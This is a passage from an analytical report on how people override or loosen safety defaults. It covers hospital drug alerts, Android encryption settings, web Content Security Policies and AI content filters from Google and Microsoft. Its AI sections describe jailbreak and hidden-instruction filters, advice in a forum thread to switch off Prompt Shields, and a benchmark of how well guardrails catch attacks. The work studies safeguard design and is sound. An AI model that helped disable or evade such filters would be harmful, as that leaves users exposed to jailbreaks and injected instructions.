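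The middle alerts are a fairer test, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts with ranking and 10% without. The slide suggests that doctors at the first hospital were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. In the clinics, 77% of alerts were the mildest kind and interrupted nobody. But differences between the two hospitals' doctors, patients or software might account for some of the gap.

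Doctors also distinguished between alerts that looked alike. In the clinics, they accepted 91% of middle alerts about ordering two similar migraine drugs together, but only 28% of those about a common pairing of an anti-nausea drug and a steroid. This suggests they weren't dismissing every alert by reflex.

### Does removing some alerts make doctors heed the rest?

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tested the fatigue theory in January 2014 by turning off drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

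To see which alerts people were responding to, the researchers looked separately at orders that had raised only one.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Same drug ordered twice | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without anyone paying more attention. The figure from before the change mixes intermediate and severe alerts, which the hospital couldn't separate afterwards. Suppose there were as many severe alerts before the change as after it, and staff accepted 3.9% of them in both periods. The remaining 14,756 alerts would then have been intermediate, with 223 accepted, or 1.5%. Removing these would raise the overall acceptance rate even if nobody behaved differently. The researchers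 warn that they might have found no change if they could have compared only severe alerts.

The other types of alert are more informative because the hospital hadn't changed them. It had hoped that staff would pay more attention to them once there were fewer interruptions. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts didn't change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. This counts against the simple form of the compliance budget, in which removing one burden frees up patience for others. A defender could reply that staff were still far over budget, since about one order in six still raised an alert. The alerts were also badly designed. They all appeared in the same font and colour, and doctors had to click a button to learn which drugs were involved.

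By the same rough figures, the change still spared staff 66 alerts for every order cancellation it prevented. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how many of those cancellations would have protected a patient, and the hospital didn't measure harm to patients.

### When most overrides are justified

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, ranking alerts by severity did little to make doctors accept the gravest ones. The hospital sorts drug interactions into "very severe", "severe" and "other". To override a very severe alert, a doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts in two years.

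The hospital's pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and mostly agreed with the doctors, recommending a change in only 3.2%. If those overrides were typical, the doctor and a pharmacist would have agreed to dismiss about 85% of all the very severe alerts.

One crude rule caused many of the false alarms. The software checked for conflicting drugs within seven days either side of a new order, whether or not the patient would take them at the same time. So a doctor who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got an alert, even if the patient had stopped taking the first. Half of all alerts were for pairs of blood thinners. When pharmacists reviewed overrides of these alerts, they found that the patient was on both drugs in 1.1% of cases, and in all of those the doctor accepted the pharmacist's advice.

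Switching off the blood-thinner alert would have halved a hospital's very severe alerts, but it would also have removed a check that sometimes caught a dangerous mistake. A better rule could have removed most of the false alarms and kept the check. As with Fedora's narrower SELinux policy, some of the problems that make people want an off switch are better solved by repairing the safeguard.

Leuven's override rate isn't unusual. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. For allergy alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports an override rate of 98.9% in 2023. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, so that label made almost no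 difference to what doctors did.

Yet doctors who override an alert don't necessarily want it removed. In a survey at Leuven, 88% of the 173 doctors whose answers were analysed rated the system at least moderately useful. Only about one doctor in ten replied, and those who did may have liked the system more than their colleagues did. They also disagreed about which alerts to remove. The blood-thinner alert got 56 votes as the least useful and 53 as the most useful. If doctors could switch off individual alerts for themselves, they would probably make quite different choices, which is an argument against a single setting for the whole hospital.

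### Drivers, doctors and deployers

The car studies are the best evidence so far that people with separate switches turn off the safeguard that bothers them and keep the others. But drivers can identify that safeguard more easily than most deployers can. When the steering wheel vibrates at the edge of a lane, the driver knows which system to switch off, while a deployer who can't tell which filter is causing the trouble may loosen several. Drivers also differ from deployers because, like the F-16 pilots, they are protecting themselves. Both differences suggest that deployers would be less likely than drivers to keep the safeguards that don't bother them.

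Doctors differ from deployers in that they can dismiss one alert and carry on, which a deployer can't do with a filter that blocks. A hospital can tolerate doctors overriding 90% of alerts, but a chatbot firm could hardly keep a filter that blocked many customers if 90% of those blocks were wrong. The override rates are more relevant to permission prompts in coding agents, which also let a person approve and continue.

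The hospital itself is a closer match for a deployer. Bayview licensed its drug database from one company and its ordering software from another, then chose which alerts to show. Its medication safety committee saw that staff rarely accepted alerts and that other hospitals showed fewer. It raised the threshold for one type of alert, left the allergy and duplicate alerts on, and got approval from a second committee. At Leuven, a group of doctors and pharmacists regraded the most serious interactions in the supplier's database. Both hospitals adjusted part of a package they could have treated as a nuisance. But hospitals employ pharmacists who understand the alerts, and they may worry about being sued for turning them off, whereas a small software firm may lack that expertise and may not worry about lawsuits.

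None of these studies replaced people's separate switches with a single one to see what they would do. The closest was a button in some Mazdas that turned off several driver-assistance systems at once, until the next time the car started. In all 254 of these cars, the lane system's permanent menu setting was on. But Cox and colleagues didn't record use of the button, so some owners may have been pressing it on every trip.

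## How do developers use security settings they can adjust in detail?

Drivers who disliked lane warnings could switch off that one system and keep the others. Many software developers have much finer controls, which let them relax a security rule for a single internet address and leave it in force everywhere else. If developers always made the narrowest change that solved their problem, they would give up very little protection.

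App and website developers also resemble AI deployers more than drivers do, because their settings mostly protect other people.

### Android's block on unencrypted connections

When an app sends a password over an unencrypted connection, an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network can read it. In 2018, Google made Android block unencrypted connections by default in apps designed for Android 9 or later. From late 2019, its app store required new apps and updates to be designed for those versions.

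A developer whose app needs an unencrypted connection can override the block in two ways. One line in the app's main settings allows unencrypted connections to every address. A separate file, called the Network Security Configuration, can allow them to every address or only to those the developer names. The file also controls which certificates the app trusts as proof of a server's identity. Developers can use it to make an app stricter than the default, for example through certificate pinning, where the app accepts only particular certificates from a given server.

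Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free Android apps and found 99,212 with a custom Network Security Configuration file, which lets developers adjust how an app secures its connections. Of these 99,212 apps, 88.87% had settings weaker than the default, and only 0.67% used pinning, which limits the certificates an app will trust. The researchers concluded that customisation is often harmful.

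But developers content with the default had no reason to write a file, so the 99,212 apps are mostly those whose developers wanted something changed. Each app has at most one file, which means about 7.4% of all apps had custom settings and 6.6% used them to weaken the default. A study of AI deployers would be misleading in the same way if it looked only at those who had opened the filter settings.

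The 6.6% is also misleading because it makes developers look more content than they were. Over half the apps were designed for older versions of Android, which allowed unencrypted connections anyway, so their developers had no block to remove. The figure also leaves out developers who used the one-line switch. Of the 565,910 apps the block applied to, 84,060 loosened it through the file and 174,369 through the one-line switch. Together, that is 46% of those apps, or about 42% if the two counts overlap as much as possible.

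| Apps counted | Share that weakened the default |
|---|---|
| Apps with a custom file | 89% |
| All apps, through the file | 6.6% |
| Apps subject to the block, through the file | 15% |
| Apps subject to the block, by either method | 42–46% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a strict default, and another study supports it. For *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*, Possemato and Fratantonio (2020) downloaded 125,419 of the most installed apps in mid-2019 and found that 16,332, or 13%, used the file or the one-line switch. They downloaded the apps again in spring 2020, after the app store's new requirement had taken effect, and found that 33% of the 108,542 they could still get used one or the other. Their figures imply that about 46% of the apps subject to the block had loosened it.

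The timing suggests that the strict default prompted developers to use the settings. Google had introduced the settings file in 2016, but Oltrogge and colleagues found that few apps used it until early 2019, soon after Android began blocking unencrypted connections. This is some of the better evidence for the change link in the bundling claim, although nobody assigned the default at random.

Popular apps were also more likely to have a file. Among apps with more than 50,000 downloads, the share ranged from 11% to 47%, compared with 4% to 9% among less popular apps. This fits the prediction that the largest deployers will be the first to abandon an overly strict default, though large companies also have more engineers and more complicated apps.

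Even so, the strict default protected many more apps than a loose one would have. Of the 769,412 apps designed for older versions, at most 0.3% had chosen to block unencrypted connections. Under the strict default, 54% to 58% kept the block. Some of the difference probably comes from the age of the apps, and many apps without the block may encrypt everything anyway. But a developer who leaves a loose default alone sees nothing break and so has no reason to look for a stricter setting, and the same applies to a deployer whose AI filter is off by default.

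### One address or every address?

Of the 84,060 apps that loosened the block through the file, 57,123 allowed unencrypted connections to every address and 26,937 allowed them only to named addresses. The one-line switch always applies to every address, so if we include the apps that used it, only about one in ten apps that loosened the block limited the exception to named addresses.

Developers were more selective between safeguards. Android also ignores certificates that someone has added to the phone by hand, which makes it harder for a person with access to the phone to spy on its owner. The file has a separate setting for this rule, and 8,606 apps used it to trust such certificates again. Even if all of them had also allowed unencrypted connections, they would make up less than a tenth of the 88,769 apps that did so through the file. Most developers who loosened one rule therefore left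 the other alone, much as Honda owners kept their collision warnings. (The certificate rule rarely interferes with an app's normal work, so few developers had a reason to change it.)

Many developers copied their settings from elsewhere. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps with settings pasted unchanged from the instructions for MoPub, a software library that displays advertisements. These settings allowed unencrypted connections to every address except example.com, a placeholder that the apps had no reason to contact.

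Other advertising libraries gave similar instructions. Possemato and Fratantonio checked 29 popular ones and found that 11 required developers to allow unencrypted connections to every address, and none explained the risk. They then ran a game containing MoPub ten times, for ten minutes each time. The library contacted 83 addresses, all but one over encrypted connections. The unencrypted connection fetched an image from one of MoPub's own servers.

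However, MoPub could not have listed the addresses it needed, because advertisers bid for each space just before the advertisement appears and the library doesn't know in advance where the content will come from. The game's developer needed to exempt the library, but Android only allowed exemptions for addresses. Possemato and Fratantonio built a version of Android that allows exemptions for libraries, adding fewer than 30 lines of code.

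An AI provider that offers scoped exceptions could make the same mistake. If it lets deployers exempt particular phrases from a self-harm filter, a company that transcribes psychiatrists' notes would probably still ask for the whole filter to be off, because it can't list every phrase a psychiatrist might use. An exception for its transcription product would suit the company much better.

Advertising libraries explain only part of the loosening. Among apps with custom settings in the first set, about 90% of those with one of these libraries allowed unencrypted connections, but so did about 84% of those without.

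Some developers didn't need the exception. Oltrogge and colleagues found that 8,935 apps had exempted addresses that already supported encryption. They describe such exemptions as usually unnecessary, but these apps are only about a quarter of those that named specific addresses, and the researchers could not run the same check on apps that had exempted all addresses.

To see whether the looser settings exposed user data, they monitored 40 apps that had allowed unencrypted connections. Of 20 apps chosen at random, 13 sent user data without encryption. Of 20 chosen because they were likely to handle sensitive data, 11 did, and all 11 sent login details such as passwords or email addresses. The other 16 apps sent no unencrypted user data during the test, so their developers may have given up the protection unnecessarily.

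Makers of AI products loosen the same settings. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) identified three chatbot apps whose files allowed unencrypted connections, which could expose what people tell the chatbot about their health. One of the apps allowed them to its own server and to an address belonging to Amazon. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found that allowing unencrypted connections was also the most common fault in shopping apps' network settings.

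According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, Google plans to deprecate the one-line switch in a future release, and apps that need unencrypted connections should instead list the addresses in the file. This may encourage narrower exceptions, but developers can still use the file to exempt every address, as 57,123 apps had already done.

### Website rules that protect nobody

Website owners can adjust security settings in even more detail. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, for instance by hiding the code in a comment. The code can steal the visitor's login or act in the visitor's name. As a second line of defence, a website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules about what the page may load. The owner can write separate rules for scripts, images, fonts and other content.

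A typical policy lists the addresses from which scripts may come. The browser then also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because it can't tell the owner's from an attacker's. Many websites depend on inline scripts and stop working properly without them. The owner can fix this by adding the keyword "unsafe-inline" to the policy, but then an attacker's inline scripts can run too.

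For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) collected Content Security Policies from a search index of about 106 billion pages. They found 26,011 distinct policies, of which 22,425 were in force and meant to restrict scripts. Of these, 94.68% had at least one of the four faults the team checked for, any of which lets an attacker bypass the policy.

| Fault | Share of policies |
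|---|---|
| Allows inline scripts | 87.63% |
| Lists an address that an attacker can use to run code | 79.17% |
| Allows scripts from any address | 21.48% |
| Has no rule for plug-ins such as Flash | 9.4% |

The researchers suggest that some websites allowed inline scripts only while they rewrote their pages. But 51% of the 2,437 strictest policies also failed, even though they blocked inline scripts and didn't let scripts load from just any address.

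Long lists of addresses caused many of these failures, because one unsafe address is enough to defeat the whole list. If each address had a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, a list of 12, the median length, would be entirely safe only 54% of the time. The team could get round 94.8% of real policies that listed 12 addresses. Many websites trusted the same popular addresses, and 14 of the 15 most common ones hosted something an attacker could use.

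A website has no CSP unless its owner adds one, and only about 0.16% of host names had one. A useless policy therefore left visitors about as exposed to malicious scripts as they were on most other websites, whereas Android developers who loosened the block left users worse off than they would have been under the default. A useless CSP can still do harm if the owner believes it protects the website and takes less care elsewhere.

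Counting the websites that have a security policy overstates how many are protected. Over 1.6 million host names had a Content Security Policy, but for 99.34% of them it gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Similarly, an AI provider that counts the deployers with a filter switched on may include some whose thresholds or exceptions let almost everything through.

### Why developers write weak policies

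For *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 developers who had worked with CSP to learn why policies are often missing or weak. They then watched the developers write a policy for a small web application that contained several common obstacles, such as inline scripts. Ten blamed a lack of time or money, and half admitted that security often comes second during development. One said, "It's very easy to break your site with CSP." By the time anyone thinks about a policy, the website may be full of old inline code, and adding "unsafe-inline" takes much less work than rewriting that code.

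Third-party code added to the problems with the developers' own code. Four developers complained that advertisements or other companies' libraries forced them to loosen policies their own code could have met. Android developers had the same trouble with advertising libraries.

Online guides made matters worse by presenting nonces, a safer way to approve scripts, mainly as a solution for inline scripts, while their standard examples allowed whole addresses. A nonce is a random code, attached to a script, that changes every time the page loads. The browser runs only scripts with the right code, which an attacker can't guess. In the coding task, ten developers allowed an entire outside address when they needed a script from it, and none used a nonce for this, though it was the easiest secure solution.

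Some websites may need a CSP only to pass a security check. Four developers said they added one because of security consultants or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Roth and colleagues describe the policy as, at worst, a box to tick after such a test. Some online security scanners check only whether a policy exists, so a website can use "unsafe-inline" to pass the scan without breaking anything. An AI deployer whose customer asks only whether its filters are on has a similar temptation to keep them on at a weak setting.

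Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. The developers all had experience with CSP and probably knew more about it than most, which makes their difficulties more striking.

Building a Content Security Policy (CSP) into the tools developers use might help. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Warn if Secure or How to Deal with Security by Default in Software Development?*, a laboratory study in which 30 students were asked to add a Google map to a page using a web framework that enforced a CSP by default. The researchers concluded that the default had benefits but could weaken security unless it came with clear information. Roth and colleagues summarise the result more bluntly, as evidence that enforcing CSP by default doesn't increase security. The students had less to lose than a company would if their page turned out to be insecure.

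### Trying out rules without enforcing them

Website owners can use report-only mode to find out what a policy would break. The browser allows everything but reports whatever the policy would have blocked, much like SELinux's permissive mode. Owners can then fix the website or the policy before any visitor notices a problem. Four of the 12 developers used the mode this way on live websites.

The reports can be hard to use because browser extensions add their own code to pages, which triggers false alarms. Five developers complained about these false alarms, and four described being flooded with reports. One recalled a faulty policy that produced hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the server that collected them.

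Many websites never get beyond report-only mode. Roth and others traced policies from 2012 to 2018 in a public archive of old web pages. They found that 251 of the 449 websites that tried content restrictions in this mode, or 56%, never enforced any policy, according to *Deployed CSP Analysis*, a set of notes on such research. The researchers presumed that complexity had deterred these websites.

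Report-only mode may not have reduced protection. Without it, some of those owners might never have tried a policy, or might have enforced one that broke their websites and removed it the next day. Others may have learned from the reports that a strict policy would take months of work, and reasonably decided against it. But a trial with no end date is easy to forget. Microsoft avoided this problem by limiting the trial of its sign-in policies to 90 days.

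A similar mode for AI filters would let a deployer count the false alarms in its own traffic before choosing a threshold. A provider could limit this trial to a fixed period, after which the filter would start blocking unless the deployer decided otherwise. Harmful messages would still get through during the trial, so it would suit a new filter better than one that is already blocking them.

### When the quickest fix is to switch it off

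Developers who run into a strict default often search for the error message and find advice to remove the protection. Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, studied questions about Java security on Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Some questions concerned Spring Security, a framework that protects websites against forged requests by default. In such an attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another website where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. When the protection blocked legitimate requests, some developers followed advice to disable it, although they could have changed their own code to work with it. The posts show that such advice circulates, but they don't show how many websites went live without the protection.

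False alarms can also lead developers to give up a whole tool. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers about programs that check code for mistakes without running it. The developers thought the tools were useful, but their reasons for not using them included false alarms and badly presented warnings. Developers can usually switch off individual checks in these tools, so a shared switch can't explain why they abandon a whole tool. Their behavior fits the idea of a compliance budget better, since a developer who has to read hundreds of warnings may not think it worth the effort to find out which checks cause them.

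A recent change to PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build and run AI models, shows how an error message can point to a narrower fix. PyTorch's traditional file format can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, so a model downloaded from a stranger could take over a computer. In January 2025, version 2.6 changed the default so that PyTorch loads only the model's numerical data and a limited set of approved data types. Many older files contained other types, so they no longer opened.

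When PyTorch refuses to load a file, a developer can turn off the restriction for that loading command or approve only the data type that caused the failure. The error message explains both options and warns that the first can let the file run any code it contains. This is much more helpful than the silent failures that frustrated SELinux users. But the message starts with the option to turn off the restriction, which requires changing only one word, while a developer who approves types individually may have to do so several times.

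Nobody seems to have counted how many projects chose each option, though it would be fairly easy because many projects publish their code and its history. Researchers could compare the code before and after the change to see how many projects turned the restriction off, how many approved particular types and how many switched to a safer file format. Since the new default reached everyone who upgraded, they could also see how long the exceptions lasted.

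### Are fixed packages safer than detailed settings?

The failures of CSP support one argument for all-or-nothing packages. Detailed settings require skill, and a developer without it can write settings that give no protection. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,310 Android apps whose settings file contained a full web address where it should have had only the server's name. Android ignored those settings, and the apps built without any error message. Possemato and Fratantonio found 102 apps that used pinning, nine of which cancelled it with another setting in the same file.

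A specialist who designs a fixed package can make sure that its parts work together. Suppose 100 websites each write their own policy, and only five of the policies work, as in the CSP study. A fixed package that worked properly would protect ten websites even if the other 90 switched it off. In general, a working package protects more products than having everyone write their own rules whenever the share that keeps the package is greater than the share of homemade rules that work.

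For CSP, that means more than about 5% of websites would have to keep the package. For Android's block on unencrypted connections, more than 54% to 58% of apps would have to keep a package that allows no exceptions, because that many kept the full block when they could loosen it. The actual threshold is higher, since apps that exempted only a few addresses still had some protection.

The calculation assumes that a fixed package is possible. A strict CSP would break most websites that rely on inline scripts, and owners who refused to rewrite their pages would have to drop it. Packages may be best used for settings that depend on one another, as Microsoft's sign-in controls do, with exceptions for whatever most often causes trouble. Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed something similar for CSP, in which a script with a valid nonce can load further scripts, so owners use a single method instead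 of deciding which addresses to list.

AI content filters take much less skill to configure than CSP and don't depend on one another, so the argument from complexity is fairly weak for them. It is stronger for coding agents. A developer who writes a broad rule about which commands an agent may run can allow far more than intended, just as one unsafe address can defeat a whole CSP.

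## What can deployers change in AI content filters, and what do they change?

Google and Microsoft both let deployers set each AI content filter separately, with a few levels to choose from. Google's adjustable filters are now off by default, while Microsoft's main filters are on by default and only approved customers can switch them off.

### What Google's thresholds measure

Developers who use Google's models through the Gemini API can adjust five filters, which cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (attempts to get round the safeguards). Each filter rates the probability that a message is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The "Block most" setting stops messages rated low or above, "Block some" stops those rated medium or high, "Block few" stops only those rated high, and "Off" stops nothing. Deployers can choose a different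 setting for each filter, but they can't loosen the built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

Google's filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates the difference with "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though the second describes something worse. A deployer who loosens a filter from "Block some" to "Block few" therefore keeps protection against the content rated most likely to be unsafe, which may not be the most harmful.

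Google Cloud, which offers the same models to businesses, scores severity as well as probability. By default, it blocks a message if either score reaches the threshold. Its web console uses only probability, so the "Block few" setting can block more messages when a developer sets it in code than in the console. In its guide for app developers, Google gives medical and historical discussions of violence as examples of content with a low probability of being unsafe but a high severity. A medical chatbot could get more false alarms on Google Cloud than through the Gemini API, even with the same threshold.

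Even a single filter can bundle several kinds of content. Google's filter for dangerous content covers self-harm along with illegal goods and services, so a company that loosens it to transcribe psychiatrists' notes also loosens its protection against requests for illegal goods. Microsoft has a separate filter for self-harm.

### How Google's default went from "Block some" to "Off"

Google has changed the default for these filters at least twice since 2024.

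| Google's documentation | Default for most filters |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Block some" |
| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models, "Block some" for others |
| October 2026 | "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later |

"Block none" and "Off" both let everything through, but only "Block none" returns the filters' ratings with each answer. A deployer can use those ratings to see what a stricter setting would have blocked. A deployer who never changes the settings gets "Off", and so lacks this way to find out whether the filters would be useful.

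Google recommends "Block none" to developers who run their own moderation. But on Google Cloud, where "Off" is the default, some customers cannot use "Block none" with finished versions of a model. The October 2026 list of settings for the Gemini API does not include "Block none" at all. Some deployers may therefore find it easier to turn the filters off than to see what they would have blocked.

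Google's stated reason for the current default is "the model's inherent safety". It adds that the model's default behaviour covers most uses, and that developers should change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. In 2025, Google gave almost the same advice about a baseline that blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Developers who follow this advice used to keep the filters on, and now they keep them off. (The 2025 documentation described the default in two different ways, so a developer who read only the first passage would have thought that the filters on a newer model were on.)

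Google Cloud warns that even newer models can produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. These models may well refuse harmful requests more often by themselves, but a deployer's instructions can make harmful responses more likely. For example, one of Google Cloud's code samples tells the model to "be as mean as possible" and sets all four filters to their strictest level. The filters check the answer regardless of what the deployer has told the model to do.

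In its explanation, Google also doesn't say how much more harmful content gets through with the filters off, or how many deployers had already been switching them off. The new default changed little if most had, but a great deal if deployers resemble Android developers, who kept a strict default in over half of their apps but almost never chose the same protection when it wasn't the default.

### What Microsoft's default blocks

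Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. By default, Microsoft filters both the user's message and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything of medium or high severity. Because the thresholds are based on severity, a deployer who loosens a filter still keeps the protection against the most severe content, as far as the filter recognises it.

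Microsoft publishes definitions of each severity level, which help predict which products will have trouble. It rates medical diagnoses that mention sexual matters as low severity, so the gynaecologist's question should get through. But it rates historical references to the Holocaust as medium-severity violence, even when they don't endorse it, so a filter that worked exactly as defined would block many questions in a history course. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer summarising publications about wartime Sri Lanka complained that the filter flagged half the content for violence.

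A more accurate filter wouldn't solve this problem, because the blocks follow from the definition. If the developer raised the threshold to block only high-severity violence, the filter would also let through requests for advice on how to attack someone, which are medium severity too. The developer would need an exception for history, which a severity scale doesn't provide.

Other blocks are plain mistakes. The first post in the same thread described a chatbot meant to ask French users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter blocked this as medium-severity sexual content.

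Microsoft's labels can also mislead deployers about which settings are stricter. Microsoft's 2026 overview correctly explains that "Low" flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. But it calls "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, which is backwards. A deployer who chose "High" to be cautious would get the loosest filter available without approval, and anyone counting settings would mistake that deployer for a permissive one.

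### A filter that went from off to on

Microsoft added to its default filtering while Google was reducing its own. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced a filter that detects jailbreaks, at first as a preview. Microsoft later renamed the filter Prompt Shields, and says it protects against prompts that try to bypass the model's instructions or safety training, and against instructions hidden in documents such as emails and web pages.

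The jailbreak filter was initially optional and off by default, according to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* then announced a new default policy that included it. By November 2024, the configuration guide listed the filter as off in the text but on in a table. By February 2025, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* listed it as on in both places, but listed the filter for instructions hidden in documents as off.

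The new policy improved the default but didn't change existing customers' settings. Two companies that had never opened the settings page could therefore have different protection, depending on when they had set up their service. Similarly, Fedora's improvements to SELinux didn't reach users who had already disabled it.

Any customer could switch off the jailbreak filter, but switching off the four main filters required approval. This makes the jailbreak filter easy to give up when something goes wrong. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a customer who had loosened the violence and self-harm filters as far as possible, yet the model still refused to help with medical appointments and a job portal. Another user advised first switching off Prompt Shields, which include the jailbreak filter. A Microsoft moderator then recommended applying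 for permission to disable content filtering.

Neither of them had established that a filter was causing the refusals. When an Azure filter blocks a request, it normally returns an error that names the category, but Mujtaba was getting polite written refusals, which probably came from the model. Moving the service to another Azure region solved the problem, though nobody in the thread knew why. If Mujtaba had followed the first advice, the product might have lost its jailbreak protection and kept refusing appointments.

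Clear error messages could prevent some of these mistakes. The Gemini API now returns one code when an adjustable filter blocks a request and another for prohibited content, so a developer can tell whether changing the settings might help.

### Who may switch Microsoft's filters off?

Under the 2026 rules, every customer can change the thresholds, but turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. In December 2025, Microsoft said it was not possible to become a managed customer.

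For a small company, this amounts to a lock. Bell's team worked at a startup that had spent a year building a product that has to process sensitive material, and it met a persistent false alarm even at the loosest available threshold. Bell applied for an exception in spring 2026, but Microsoft refused, and Bell quotes the reason as "Unmanaged". That reason concerned the startup's relationship with Microsoft, not whether an exception would be safe. Microsoft may find it easier to supervise customers it knows, but the rule favours large companies over small ones with the same need.

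The rejected customers also differed in what they wanted. nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, found the filters too strict and wanted them "removed completely". Bell had run into a block in one category but asked whether Microsoft could remove the moderation requirement altogether. Müller, who transcribes psychiatrists' notes, asked for an exception for clinical phrases about self-harm. So two of the three wanted all the filtering removed, even though each filter had its own threshold, but three forum posts are too few to establish how common this is.

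Other customers weren't sure what they could change. Rehman (2025), who ran bots that handle phone numbers, reported in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* that the default filters sometimes blocked or altered the numbers. Rehman understood that a custom filter couldn't override the default one. A Microsoft moderator recommended a custom filter anyway, but added that the default might still apply without special approval.

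False alarms can also come and go by themselves. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described a prompt that turned incident reports into structured data. The self-harm filter blocked the same report about 60% of the time. Later the report got through, although nobody had changed the prompt or the settings. A deployer who had loosened the filter that week would naturally have credited that change, and might have left the filter loose.

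### Safeguards for a whole company

Microsoft also lets companies control what their engineers do. According to Microsoft's setup guide, an engineer needs a senior role in the company's account to create or edit a set of filters. That engineer can remove some controls, but can only adjust the level of the four main filters on users' messages and the model's answers, not remove them.

A company can also set minimum safeguards for all its AI products. Microsoft's compliance guide describes a page where managers can see which products fall short of the minimum and which filters are disabled. They can exempt a product, such as a test version, and keep the minimum for the rest. This scoped exception exempts the product only from the company's own rule, not from Microsoft's.

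These tools narrow the gap between one engineer's decisions and the company's. An engineer who loosens a filter may have to explain why. But someone has to create the company's rule first, and the companies with the least time for safety are probably the least likely to do so.

Controls for agents are again bundled in a way. If a deployer gives an agent its own set of controls, that set completely replaces the underlying model's controls. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on users' messages and final answers but none on its tool calls (the actions it takes with other software), so nothing checks those actions for violence. A deployer who creates a new set to change one control could lose others by leaving them out.

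### How often do commercial filters get it wrong?

A provider's default setting can only work as well as the filter it relies on. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared filters from several companies on harmless prompts and on attacks. All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters tested.

The table gives some of their results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of relevant prompts that a filter identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and Awesome contains ordinary instructions for chatbots. SAGE and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests and attacks.

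| Filter | PHTest | Awesome | SAGE | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.162 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.785 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.608 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.843 |

If every prompt in a set is harmful, a filter that catches a share *r* of them scores 2*r* / (1 + *r*). Azure's score of 0.010 on SAGE would then mean it caught about 0.5% of the requests, and Bedrock's 0.922 would mean it caught about 86%. By the same formula, Bedrock's 0.112 on Awesome would mean it let through only about 6% of ordinary prompts. Many of those prompts tell the chatbot to play a role, which is also a common way to attack a chatbot, so Bedrock's filter may have mistaken them for attacks.

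Azure's filter would therefore cause a deployer almost no trouble but catch few attacks, while Bedrock's would catch most attacks but could make some products unusable. Part of the difference comes from what the filters look for. Azure's four main categories don't include fraud or hacking, so a low score on a set of general attacks doesn't show that the filter fails to catch what it is designed to detect. Different thresholds would also give different scores.

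Enkrypt AI's filter did well, but the company's researchers helped build much of the test. They had helped create SAGE, and they put together two more sets of attacks themselves. The filter still beat the other commercial services on the two sets from elsewhere, WildJailbreak and XTRAM, so the company's involvement probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Filters also took time to check each prompt, about 0.07 seconds for Azure's and about 0.2 seconds for Bedrock's. When Kumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step about whether a prompt was harmful, it caught attacks well but took around eight seconds. A deployer might switch off a filter that slow even if it never made a mistake.

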